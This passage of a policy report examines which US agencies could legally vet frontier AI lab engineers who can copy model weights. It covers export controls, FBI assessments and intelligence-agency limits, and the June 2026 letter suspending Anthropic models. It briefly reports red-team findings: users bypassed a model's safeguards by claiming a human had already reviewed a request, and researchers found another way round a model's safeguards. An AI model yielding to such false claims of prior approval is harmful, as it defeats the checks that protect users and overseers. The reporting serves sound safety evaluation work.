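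If the US engineer joined a nuclear project, for example because the company needed someone to study detailed test results at NNSA, Energy could sponsor that engineer for a Q clearance. The foreign engineer could not normally take that job, but could go through the visitor process to do unclassified research at a national laboratory.

If the company trained its next model at Oak Ridge, the Energy Department could try to make vetting both the citizen and the foreign engineer a condition of the lease. Both could copy the same weights, but the department's existing processes would treat them very differently, so it would have to design a new one. The citizen's Q clearance would involve a full investigation, a drug test and a right to a hearing. The foreign engineer would get a check of government files and could not request a Part 710 hearing if the department refused access.

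## Could Commerce or its AI standards centre be the sponsor?

Unlike Defense and Energy, the Commerce Department has no clearance system for companies, but two of its offices deal directly with frontier AI labs. CAISI, its AI testing and standards centre, examines models that the labs choose to share. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls on civilian and dual-use technology, can stop a lab from sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee. This power to compel labs would make BIS a very different sponsor from CAISI, which depends on their cooperation.

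### What the law lets CAISSI do

CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose main statute directs it to improve measurement, support voluntary standards and work with industry. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 extended this work to AI, allowing NIST to study how to make AI systems secure and trustworthy, publish voluntary guidance and sign research agreements with companies. NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017, updated September 2026) describes a similar mix of research, testing, guidelines and standards.

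None of this authorises NIST to investigate a company's employees. NIST checks visiting researchers before they can use its buildings and computers, but those checks protect government property, as Energy's checks on laboratory visitors do. CAISI couldn't hire DCSA to investigate the employees either, because it can't pay for investigations that it has no authority to carry out.

NIST has experience writing vetting rules for others to apply. Its catalogue of security controls for federal computer systems includes screening people before they get access and rescreening them later. In 2004 President George W. Bush told Commerce to write the standard for federal identity cards. That standard requires a background investigation, which other agencies carry out. CAISI could similarly write a voluntary standard on which lab employees need vetting and how thorough it should be. This would help whichever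 agency became the sponsor, but CAISI would not request the checks or be responsible for the results.

### The testing agreements

By May 2026 the centre had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release and do related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. It had completed more than 40 assessments, and labs sometimes gave it models with weakened safeguards so testers could look for national security risks, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Its earlier work with Anthropic showed that users could get past the company's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, and Anthropic fixed the weakness.

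These agreements cover models, not the people who build them. CAISI might discover that a model gives useful help with a cyberattack, but it would not learn whether an engineer who can copy that model has a secret business partner abroad.

A lab could agree to a clause on staff security. For example, it could explain to CAISI how it screens staff, or let CAISI test whether one employee could copy the weights unnoticed. Both would fit the centre's research on AI security. But the clause could not authorise CAISI to investigate an engineer's debts and foreign contacts, because a company cannot give an agency a power that Congress has withheld.

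CAISI's existing relationship with the labs is a reason to give it some role, especially as OpenAI and others would rather have a civilian agency than the NSA evaluate their models. But vetting could damage that relationship. CAISI needs labs to show it their most dangerous unreleased work, and they might become less open if it could also take engineers off a project.

### CAISSI in late 2026

The Biden administration set up the centre as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration first renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026.

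The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Vetting 3,000 lab staff through DCSA would cost a sponsor outside the Defense Department about $7.2 million in the first year, on the assumptions used earlier. That is almost three-quarters of the centre's budget, and it excludes the cost of paying people to judge the results.

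CAISI also has no permanent director. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job after four days in April because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic, SecureWorld reports. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

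Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, an arrangement that has raised concerns about the centre's independence. The officials spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. If their account is right, it is unclear who would have the final say on a vetting programme at CAISSI. The centre also lacks permanent legal standing, according to SecureWorld, and may not last in its present form for the many years that an engineer might have access to model weights. Congress might address this through a bill such as the FRONTIER Act, which proposes a new under secretary.

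### How the deemed-export rule works

BIS has much stronger powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control exports of civilian technology that could also have military uses, and BIS applies it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Act counts releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. This allows BIS to control what a lab in San Francisco shares with its own staff.

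A lab deciding whether it needs a licence for an employee would work through these steps:

1. It checks whether the EAR covers the technology or source code. They generally exclude published information.
2. It checks whether the employee is a "foreign person". US citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum are not.
3. It decides whether the work would involve a "release". Seeing something briefly or having theoretical access to it is not necessarily enough.
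4. It treats any release as an export to the employee's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.
5. It looks up whether that technology needs a licence for that country and whether an exception applies. Just Security notes that exceptions allow some releases to nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.
6. If it needs a licence, it applies for one and keeps the employee away from the controlled work until BIS decides.

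The foreign engineer in the worked example would count as a foreign person while on a temporary visa but not after getting a green card. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer charged with bugging OpenAI, became a permanent resident five years before the company hired him. BIS therefore couldn't have used the deemed-export rule to examine him, even if OpenAI's models had been on its control list.

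BIS has no standing control on model weights, so they were not on the list. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added a control under classification 4E091. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally removed the classification on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A lab therefore doesn't ordinarily need a licence to let a foreign engineer handle a commercial model's weights.

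A model's output might require a licence. Just Security argues that some answers could be controlled technology, particularly when staff test a model's knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks. Someone who runs those tests might need a licence even without access to the weights.

If BIS restored the control, it would have a better legal case for covering engineers who handle weights than for covering people who only use the model. Those engineers are also the people whom supporters of vetting most want to check. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls direct access to weights "probably a technology release", because the weights are the technology. Someone who only queries the model never sees them. A lab could still argue that weights, which people can't read, are more like object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which the deemed-export rule excludes.

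### A licence for one foreign employee

Each application covers one foreign person and includes a résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will be diverted. The lab also has to describe the job, the technology and its safeguards. The State, Defense and Energy departments can review the application, and officials can draw on intelligence reports. BIS is supposed to decide within 90 days or send the case to the President, although time spent waiting for information can be excluded from that limit. BIS can grant the licence with conditions.

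This is probably the closest the government now comes to vetting people who work on a company's own products outside a government contract. Officials could draw on information about a foreign engineer that the lab doesn't have. But the review is much narrower than a background investigation. Officials start from what the employer sends them, and they don't normally interview the engineer's neighbours or examine bank records. They want to know whether technology will reach the wrong country or user, so an engineer who planned to sell the weights to an American rival might not worry them.

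The foreign engineer would also have fewer rights than someone seeking a clearance. The lab is the applicant, so only the lab could appeal to BIS. The Act exempts export-control decisions from the ordinary rules on judicial review, although a constitutional claim may still be possible. The Act also forbids BIS to charge for licence applications, so the bureau would have to pay for the reviews from its own budget.

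### Technology control plans and "substantive contacts"

Companies can reduce the number of licences they need if their technology control plan separates the few jobs that involve controlled technology from the rest. BIS looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Just Security recommends that labs also log staff prompts and the model's answers, a precaution other industries have not needed. Most companies record who opened which file, but a model can generate controlled information that was never in a file.

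The company does the screening under such a plan. BIS can make the plan a condition of a licence, but doing so doesn't give the company access to government files.

The State Department has a more specific test for foreign ties in section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), its rules on arms exports. The section mainly helps foreign companies that lawfully receive unclassified American military technology and employ people of several nationalities. These companies can rely on a clearance from their own government or screen employees for "substantive contacts" with countries under US arms restrictions. Such contacts include regular travel, continuing relationships, business ties, a home in one of those countries, payments from there and other behaviour that suggests a risk of diversion.

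Nationality alone doesn't disqualify anyone. An Iranian-born engineer at a British company could pass if they had no remaining ties to Iran, but one who visited Tehran every few months would be presumed a risk unless the State Department decided otherwise. BIS has a similar test for foreign companies that share civilian technology with their staff.

A US lab could borrow this test and apply it to both engineers, since a US citizen can also have business partners in China. It is fairer than excluding people because of their passports, but it would not have counted Alfozan's 20 trips to Saudi Arabia, which isn't on the State Department's list of restricted countries. A lab would also rely heavily on employees' own answers, and someone hiding a contact would leave it out.

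The test wouldn't remove every restriction on Chinese engineers either. The State Department's policy is to refuse licences to share military technical data with Chinese nationals. A lab can't always predict whether a model's answer will contain such data, so Just Security suggests the lab may have to keep these engineers away from some weapons-related tests, though not from the models generally.

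### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

BIS has used its powers over a lab's staff once, after concerns about a model's safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that a US company told senior officials that researchers had found a way round the safeguards on one of Anthropic's new models. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) identifies the company as Amazon and reports that the administration thought Anthropic had not taken the concerns seriously. Anthropic replied that the technique it had reviewed found only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

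The order of 12 June that led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5 was an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter tells a company it now needs a licence for something the published rules might not control. Lutnick required an "individually-validated license" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). BIS usually uses such letters to restrict deals with particular buyers, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented, according to another Just Security article.

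The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the company's foreign employees lost access to models that some of them had presumably helped build. No public account suggests that officials suspected any of these employees.

Lutnick cited the 2018 Act's provision on interim controls for emerging technologies and an EAR rule on diversion to foreign military intelligence. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that officials feared the models could reach such users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. That fear does not obviously justify a licence requirement for a Canadian engineer in San Francisco. Mayer Brown also notes that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. This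 objection is stronger for Anthropic's customers than for the employees who worked directly with the weights.

Members of Congress wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask about what looked like a significant new use of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. It dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026), so the courts never settled whether BIS had the authority it claimed.

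Anthropic's foreign employees got Mythos 5 back before most customers did. In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted them, a list of trusted organisations and those organisations' foreign staff, but Fable 5 remained restricted. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports. The employees had gone without Mythos 5 for two weeks and without Fable 5 for 18 days.

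BIS had an ideal opportunity to demand vetting when it granted the exemption, because Anthropic badly wanted its models back and its foreign staff could not use them without the government's permission. Yet the passages of the letter that Axios published exempt all those employees at once and mention no check on any of them. Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards", which Lutnick did not describe, so screening may have been part of the deal. The simpler explanation is that Commerce was worried about users outside the company and had unintentionally covered staff with a rule meant for customers.

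The threat remains. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools" it could use if they didn't follow the voluntary process for sharing models before release, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that such letters didn't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. So BIS could block a lab's foreign staff faster and with less outside review than it could license them.

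### The US citizen

When the lab gives weights to the US engineer in San Francisco, it isn't exporting them, so BIS has nothing to license. Lutnick's June order also covered "in-country" transfers, but in export law these are transfers within a foreign country.

BIS could act if the citizen sent controlled weights abroad. It has agents who investigate suspected violations, and the courts can impose heavy penalties. BIS can also restrict some help that Americans give to foreign military intelligence. But these powers depend on what someone does or is about to do, so they don't let BIS examine a citizen whom nobody suspects.

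A foreign intelligence service that knew BIS was checking the foreign engineer's travel and contacts but not the citizen's would have a good reason to recruit the citizen, who can copy the same file. An employee who is a permanent resident would be just as attractive a target, since BIS would have no more power to check that person than to check the citizen.

### Could licence conditions become vetting?

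BIS might be able to narrow the gap through the conditions it attaches to licences. It could place a model's weights under export controls and then offer the lab one broad authorisation for its foreign staff, instead of a separate licence for each. In return, the lab would adopt a technology control plan that required vetting for everyone who could copy the weights. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could publish a control with technical thresholds, using a temporary category for items not yet on its main list. A published control would at least treat all labs alike, unlike private letters.

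A lab that remembered June might accept quickly. Some conditions would also protect against citizens without investigating them. For example, BIS could require two people to approve any copying of the weights, which would apply equally to both engineers. It could justify the rule as a way to stop controlled technology from leaving the country, whoever tried to take it.

Requiring the lab to investigate the US engineer would be harder to defend, because BIS would be using its power over the foreign engineer's access to examine someone whose access it can't regulate. The Supreme Court's decision in *Schneider v. Smith* suggests courts might resist this. BIS could reply that the lab was free to refuse the bargain, but the lab would have little real choice if it couldn't employ its foreign researchers otherwise.

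Screening only foreign staff could also violate federal law, which restricts employment discrimination based on citizenship and national origin. Export rules don't excuse unnecessary questions about either. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department accused it of using export checks in ways that discriminated against non-citizens, including permanent residents. A lab would need to base its screening on the access each job involves and keep it separate from deciding whose access requires an export licence.

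Even if the conditions were lawful, the lab would do most of the vetting with private information. Officials might consult intelligence on the foreign engineer before approving a licence, but only the lab would check the citizen.

BIS may also have limited control over such a programme. It said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that its November rule on remote access to chips was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Kessler told the House committee that assessing the risks of frontier models was a job for NIST's centre. BIS would therefore rely on CAISSI, which has a small budget and an acting director, to identify which models were dangerous enough to justify vetting the people who could copy them.

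## Could an intelligence agency or the FBI be the sponsor?

Intelligence agencies and the FBI know more than anyone else in government about which people and companies work for foreign spy services. Suppose one of the two engineers once did paid consulting for a small firm in Singapore. A DCSA investigator could confirm that the firm existed and had paid the engineer, but an agency that had followed a foreign intelligence service for years might know that the service had set up the firm to find scientists worth recruiting.

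A sponsor doesn't have to hold these files itself, though. In ordinary vetting, investigators already ask the FBI to search its records, and sometimes the CIA too. An intelligence agency would be a better sponsor only if it could do more than answer such requests. It might be able to, because an analyst who read an engineer's whole questionnaire could recognise a front company that an automated search for names would miss.

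However, the law allows most of these agencies to investigate people only to protect the agencies' own secrets. The FBI can investigate private employees more broadly, but its job is to find spies and criminals, not to certify that everyone else is trustworthy.

### NSA

NSA already works closely with companies. Its AI Security Center is part of the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which helps defence contractors and other businesses resist foreign hackers, as Horizon explains. Defense Department contractors can get free services, including scans for weaknesses that an outsider could exploit and a filter that blocks known malicious websites. In providing these services, NSA examines contractors' networks but does not vet their employees.

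NSA's technical support for defence contractors is a good precedent for protecting a lab's servers, but not for vetting its engineers. The White House's NSPM-11 lists this kind of support separately from help with vetting, so NSA could expand it without checking anyone's background.

*Executive Order 12333* (1981, last amended in 2008) divides intelligence work among the agencies. It makes the NSA's director responsible for intercepting foreign communications, overseeing the security of the government's most sensitive networks, and setting security rules for the units under the director's control. None of these duties concerns the staff of private companies.

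NSA's personnel-security law has the same limit, since it covers only people who work at NSA or go there on assignment. Congress passed it in 1964, a few years after two NSA analysts, William Martin and Bernon Mitchell, defected to the Soviet Union. The law requires a full investigation and a clearance. A lab engineer sent to install a model inside NSA would need this vetting, but a colleague who stayed in San Francisco would not.

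Executive Order 12333 lets intelligence agencies investigate contractors and "other persons with similar associations" when they need to protect their own activities, information, property or staff. If NSA relied on a lab's model, it could argue that an engineer who tampered with the weights would endanger its work. This resembles the Defense Department's argument for vetting staff at labs that sell to it. NSA's argument would not cover a model it had never used.

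### The Director of National Intelligence

As Security Executive Agent, Jay Clayton has more influence over vetting than any other intelligence official. He sets standards, can designate the agencies that investigate and adjudicate, and oversees how they do it. But these powers cover only people who work for or with the government, so he could not bring the two engineers into the system by writing a new standard. He could write one for another sponsor to use, perhaps with more lenient rules on past drug use for people who handle only commercial weights.

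His own office is badly suited to investigating people because Executive Order 12333 lets it collect information only openly or from public sources, and it has no force of field investigators like DCSA's.

One part of the office, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), looks more promising because its director heads national counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping foreign spying (50 U.S.C. § 3382), but § 3383 forbids it to carry out counterintelligence investigations or operations. A lawyer might argue that a background check with the engineer's consent is personnel security and so falls outside the ban, but the check would still need a legal basis, and § 3383 doesn't provide one.

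Under section 3383, the centre has a clear duty to deal with companies. It develops standards for assessing how vulnerable critical technologies are to foreign spying, runs outreach to the private sector and coordinates public warnings. It could therefore teach a lab how foreign services approach engineers and publish a guide to the ties that deserve attention, but it could not investigate the lab's staff.

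Even this limited role depends on having enough staff. In 2024 the centre was building up its outreach to companies in critical technologies, according to Federal News Network's *NCSC seeks to expand counterintelligence outreach*. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, announced cuts of more than 40 percent to her office. NCSC's website still lists outreach among its functions, but that doesn't show how many officers it can spare to visit AI labs. Planning a programme for several labs as if NCSC still had its 2024 capacity would be risky.

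Congress might restrict Clayton's office further. Section 308 of the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill the Senate Intelligence Committee approved in May, would deny the Director of National Intelligence any "police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers or internal security functions". Clayton could still set vetting standards, but a lab programme he ran himself would be hard to distinguish from an internal security function.

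### The CIA

That restriction already applies to the CIA. Section 3036 of title 50 denies its director police, subpoena and law-enforcement powers, and internal security functions. The rule dates from 1947, when some members of Congress worried that a central intelligence agency could become a secret police force. Executive Order 12333 allows the CIA to do counterintelligence work only if it does not take on internal security functions within the United States.

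Neither text defines "internal security functions", and the CIA can vet its own employees in Virginia. Screening an American company's staff to protect that company's property has much less to do with the agency's own needs. The engineers' consent would make the screening less intrusive, but it would not change whose security the CIA was protecting. A court or a congressional committee would also be suspicious because of the CIA's history. During the Vietnam War, the agency kept files on thousands of Americans in a programme called CHAOS, which a Senate committee led by Frank Church later investigated.

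The agency could still help another sponsor. It could search its files for the Singapore firm or for a university laboratory where the foreign engineer once worked. It also deals with friendly foreign intelligence services, which might know about an engineer's earlier life. This would help with a British engineer but very little with a Chinese one, because the United States could hardly rely on China's security service to say whether it had recruited the engineer.

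### The FBI

The FBI is the only one of these bodies whose ordinary work covers private employees inside the United States. Under Executive Order 12333, its director coordinates counterintelligence there. Stealing trade secrets is also a federal crime, with heavier penalties if the theft is meant to benefit a foreign government. So the FBI can investigate an engineer suspected of selling model weights, even though the government doesn't own the weights.

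The rules for these investigations come from guidelines that Attorney General Michael Mukasey issued in 2008. They allow agents to start with an "assessment", which doesn't require any facts suggesting that a particular person has done something wrong. In an assessment, agents may:

- search public sources and government records
- interview people and ask companies for information
- use informants
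- watch someone in public

They may not use more intrusive methods, such as tapping a phone or demanding bank records, without information that justifies opening an investigation. Some of these methods also require a court order.

An assessment must still have an authorised purpose, such as detecting a threat to national security. The FBI's internal manual forbids assessments based on groundless speculation, or solely on someone's ethnicity, religion or political speech. An agent could not open one on the foreign engineer just because of where the engineer was born.

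The FBI might be able to use assessments to check everyone with access to weights, because the guidelines allow agents to look for potential targets of spying and for their vulnerabilities. A frontier lab is a target, and an engineer who can copy its best model is a vulnerability. Agents could reasonably ask the lab who can copy the weights and whether it would notice if someone did.

Opening a file on each of those people would stretch the guidelines much further. Agents use an assessment to find out whether there is anything to investigate, and then either continue or close it, whereas vetting is meant to produce a decision about access, followed by years of further checks. A closed assessment means that agents found no reason to go on, and a lab would be wrong to treat it as proof that someone is trustworthy. *Schneider v. Smith* is also a warning against stretching a general protective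 power that far.

The FBI investigates the backgrounds of some people who aren't suspected of wrongdoing, including many presidential nominees. But those people are candidates for government positions, so this work doesn't give the FBI an independent reason to vet engineers at a private company.

### Name checks and what agents may tell a lab

In a name check, the FBI searches its investigative files for a person, including files in which someone else was the main subject. The search could show, for example, that an engineer's business partner had mentioned the engineer in an interview about smuggling computer chips. A match may also be harmless, such as when the engineer witnessed a crime or shares a name with someone else, so an analyst has to read the file.

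Other federal agencies can request FBI name checks as part of their own vetting, but a lab cannot. The FBI's files would therefore be most useful to a sponsor that already had authority to vet the engineers, and having those files doesn't give the FBI that authority.

The 2008 guidelines give the FBI more freedom to tell a company what agents have found. The FBI may share information with private parties when the person concerned consents, or when sharing it is necessary to prevent a crime or a threat to national security. Agents could tell the lab about a concern if either engineer consented, and could warn it without consent if they believed the engineer was about to copy weights for a foreign government.

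Even when an agency is allowed to warn a lab, it may not be required to. Intelligence agencies have a formal duty to warn people about threats of killing, serious injury or kidnapping, but the directive that creates this duty doesn't cover theft. Agents may prefer to stay silent because a warning could reveal an informant or alert a suspect they are watching. Laws also restrict what they can disclose from classified files, grand juries and national security wiretaps, so the lab might be told only that it should limit someone's access.

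### Does Executive Order 12333 authorise vetting?

Much of the order protects "United States persons", who include citizens, people an agency knows to be permanent residents, and most companies incorporated in the United States. The US engineer and the lab qualify, but the foreign engineer, who is on a temporary visa, does not. The order therefore leaves agencies freer to collect information about the foreign engineer, even though clearance rules favour the citizen.

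An intelligence agency may collect, keep or share information about a US person only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. Those procedures must permit it to handle several kinds of information, two of which look helpful to a vetting programme: information collected with the person's consent, and information from "a lawful personnel, physical, or communications security investigation".

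The wording is difficult to read as permission to vet anyone who signs a form, though supporters of an NSA programme could read it that way. "Lawful" implies that an investigation already has a legal basis. The procedures must also be consistent with Part 1 of the order, which sets out each agency's duties, and the personnel investigations in Part 1 are for protecting the agencies themselves. The two allowances therefore govern what an agency may do with information it has some other reason to collect.

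A better argument relies on another clause in Part 1, which tells intelligence agencies to perform other duties "related to intelligence activities" that the President assigns. NSA could claim that Trump assigned it vetting through NSPM-11. But Executive Order 12333 defines "intelligence activities" as activities that agencies are authorised to conduct under the order, so the argument is close to circular. NSPM-11 also makes vetting optional and leaves existing authority unchanged. Trump could amend Executive Order 12333 without Congress, which would remove much of the doubt, but he could not repeal the statutory bans on the CIA and NCSC.

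The order also requires agencies to use the least intrusive methods feasible when they watch people inside the United States. Agencies other than the FBI generally may not physically follow a US person there unless the person works for them, used to or has applied to. So NSA couldn't follow the US engineer to a meeting with the Singapore firm, even to confirm what the engineer had written on a form. Agencies also need special procedures to have someone join an American organisation without disclosing their tie to the agency, which would make it hard to place an undercover observer in a lab.

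Finding out what NSA already knows would be difficult too. When agencies circulate intelligence reports, they usually replace a US person's name with a general description. An official who wants the name must ask for it to be "unmasked". The U.S. Senate bill would write the existing procedures into law, requiring the official to identify the report containing the name, list everyone who would receive the name and explain why each of them needs it. A sponsor that started with 3,000 engineers' names would not know which reports to ask about, so it would need NSA to search on its behalf.

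### What Congress has told the agencies to do

Recent intelligence bills have paid a lot of attention to the theft of AI models, but they focus much more on advising labs than on vetting their staff. ClearanceJobs described a provision in the fiscal 2026 intelligence bill for an AI security "playbook" covering the protection of model weights, insider threats, personnel vetting and counterintelligence. Officials were to consult AI developers about it. Congress passed that year's intelligence act in December 2025 as part of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). A playbook of that kind could help a lab design its own vetting, but it wouldn't authorise the government to carry out background checks.

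The Senate Intelligence Committee went further in its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The committee wrote that it had repeatedly heard of a gap in how the government works with AI firms on counterintelligence risks. It directed NCSC and the FBI's counterintelligence division to develop a joint strategy for giving AI companies threat intelligence and "defensive briefings", which explain how foreign services might target them. The agencies would also ask companies to volunteer information about attempts to steal models, break into their systems or sabotage them.

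This instruction is the closest Congress has come to telling the FBI and NCSC how to work with labs against spying, and it doesn't mention screening lab staff. It is in the committee's report rather than the bill, so it would not have the force of a statute even if the bill passed, although agencies usually take such instructions from their oversight committees seriously.

The committee also favoured faster clearance decisions, or "one-time read-ins", for leading AI vendors and researchers. A read-in would let someone hear a particular secret without permanently joining the cleared workforce. It might suit a lab's security chief who needed one briefing about a foreign recruiter, but it would do little to establish whether the hundreds of people with access to model weights could be trusted.

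Section 701 of the bill would have NSA's AI Security Center run a three-year pilot to share intelligence with frontier AI developers. The pilot would be far from a vetting programme. The bill defines "cleared industry personnel" as staff who already hold a clearance and need to know the information. A "covered person" must be a US citizen and provide AI services to an intelligence agency or the Defense Department. The US engineer might eventually receive a briefing if the lab sold to the government and the engineer got a clearance. The foreign engineer would not be a covered person.

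Two other provisions could affect the export-control route. Section 606 would place a counterintelligence office inside the Commerce Department, which might give BIS better advice about foreign connections. Section 709 would require the Director of National Intelligence to analyse the risks at least 90 days before Commerce granted a licence to export AI technology. If that covered deemed exports, the foreign engineer could wait three months before BIS could approve access to controlled work.

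House members have tended to favor excluding foreign nationals. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved a bill that would deny intelligence funding to the national laboratories unless they refused entry to foreigners from countries such as China, Russia and Iran. That would put heavy pressure on the laboratories to close the Energy Department's visitor route to a Chinese engineer, even if a background check found no problems. The bill would also require the FBI to account more clearly for its counterintelligence spending, which could show whether helping AI companies was taking money from other cases.

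### Warning a lab about one person

The agencies have much firmer authority to warn a lab than to screen its staff. Executive Order 12333 requires them to share intelligence with private companies when the law or the President directs it, and NSPM-11 encourages such sharing. A warning starts with something an agency already knows, such as a foreign officer's plan to approach a particular engineer, so the agency doesn't need to collect questionnaires from the rest of the staff or open new files on them.

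In late 2015, Western intelligence officials warned Twitter that Saudi Arabia was grooming one of the company's engineers, Ali Alzabarah, to spy on users, The New York Times reported in 2018. Twitter put him on leave and questioned him, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. American prosecutors charged him in 2019, when he was out of their reach, and alleged that he had looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts.

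The case shows that a warning can help but may come too late. Twitter had employed Alzabarah for about two years before the alleged recruitment, so a check when it hired him would probably have missed the danger. The warning stopped him from using his access, but only after he had allegedly taken the data, and confronting him gave him a reason to leave. A lab can't recover model weights by suspending the person who copied them, so it would need a warning before they were copied.

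If the FBI learned that a foreign service was paying the US engineer, it could open an investigation and tell the lab to restrict the engineer's access. It could do the same for the foreign engineer. NSA and the CIA might also have more information about the foreign engineer, because the rules protecting US persons would not apply. None of this would require either engineer's consent. But if no agency had noticed the payments, none would warn the lab, which would know only what it had found out for itself.

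Full screening might uncover those payments, because someone would examine both engineers' finances and contacts before anyone suspected them. None of these agencies has clear authority to screen people who work only on a commercial model. The agencies could warn the lab about a person in their files and help another sponsor interpret its findings.

As a middle course, the lab could ask everyone with access to weights to agree to a search of FBI files, and agents could contact the lab only if they found a serious concern. This would be cheaper than full background investigations and would cover both engineers. The guidelines would let agents share a finding if the engineer consented, but the FBI would still need a better reason to run thousands of routine searches than that the labs want them.

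It would also give foreign services a way to test whether the FBI knew about their agents. A service could have its agent apply for a job with access to model weights. If the agent kept that access, the service would have some reason to believe that the FBI didn't know about him. If the lab suddenly moved him to other work, the service would learn that it might have a leak.

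## Could Homeland Security or the federal personnel office do it?

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) already clears some people at private companies that have no classified contract, so they can be told about threats to the systems they run. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has orders to start building a reserve of outside AI experts, and the government can lawfully vet people who are going to work for it. Each agency has a possible reason to vet someone at a lab, but neither reason has much to do with guarding model weights.

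### Clearances for people who protect infrastructure

In 2010 President Obama issued Executive Order 13549, which set common rules for sharing classified information with state, local and tribal officials and with private companies. Within DHS, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which is separate from Commerce's AI testing centre) sponsors the clearances needed for this sharing. The agency's *Revision of a Currently Approved Information Collection* (2022) describes the people CISA sponsors as specialists with knowledge the government lacks. They are unpaid and have no federal job or contract through which they could get a clearance in the usual way.

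A federal official must nominate each person. DHS's *Private Sector Clearance Program for Critical Infrastructure* lists the officials who may do so, including staff of the agency responsible for an industry and DHS security advisers. The nominator must show that the person needs to know classified information and either sits on an industry's coordinating council or has a job protecting infrastructure. A senior official in the nominator's agency must approve the request. The nominee then fills in the standard security questionnaire, DCSA normally investigates, and DHS decides whether to grant the clearance.

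CISA did not state in its notice who pays for the investigations. DCSA bills the agency that orders an investigation, so the cost presumably falls on DHS. The cost is small. CISA expected about 550 requests a year, which would cost about $250,000 at DCSA's 2027 price for a Secret-level investigation. There seems to be no current public count of people who hold these clearances. If all 550 requests a year succeeded and everyone kept their clearance for five years, about 2,750 people would hold one.

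Obama added a second route in 2015 with Executive Order 13691, which covers classified information about cyber threats. *DHS CCIPP*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets the Secretary of Homeland Security decide who at an infrastructure company is eligible to receive this information. DHS also takes on duties like those of the security officer a cleared defence contractor must appoint. A lab could therefore receive classified briefings without setting up the security office such a contractor needs.

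### Is a frontier lab critical infrastructure?

Critical infrastructure means systems and assets so vital that disabling or destroying them would seriously damage security, the economy, or public health or safety. The regulation in eCFR gives banks and power plants as examples. CISA coordinates security across 16 sectors, none devoted to AI. The information technology sector is the closest match for a company that sells software and online services.

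Model weights don't fit the definition well because it concerns damage to the system itself. If a spy copied the weights, the lab's model would keep running and its customers might never notice. A lab would have a better case if it argued that tampering with the weights could disrupt hospitals and power companies that depend on its models. That case will get stronger as more of these organisations adopt AI, but it won't cover unreleased models.

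The government has so far tended to treat labs as suppliers to infrastructure operators. According to Horizon, Trump's June executive order directs CISA to help these operators get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models in some cases. Executive Order 13636 of 2013 directed DHS to speed up clearances for infrastructure companies' staff, prioritizing the infrastructure where an attack would do the most harm. But it barred DHS from putting commercial IT products or consumer IT services on the priority list, which would probably rule out a chatbot.

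A lab might not need to belong to a critical infrastructure sector. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6, §662*, the Secretary must open the application process for security clearances to industry councils, infrastructure owners and operators, and anyone else the Secretary considers appropriate. The Secretary could already include lab staff, but the statute opens only the application process, and each applicant would still need a reason to see classified information. Adding AI as a seventeenth sector would make nominations easier to justify, but it wouldn't let DHS investigate people who had no such reason. DHS can screen port workers more widely because Congress passed a statute allowing it.

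### From a few briefings to hundreds of engineers

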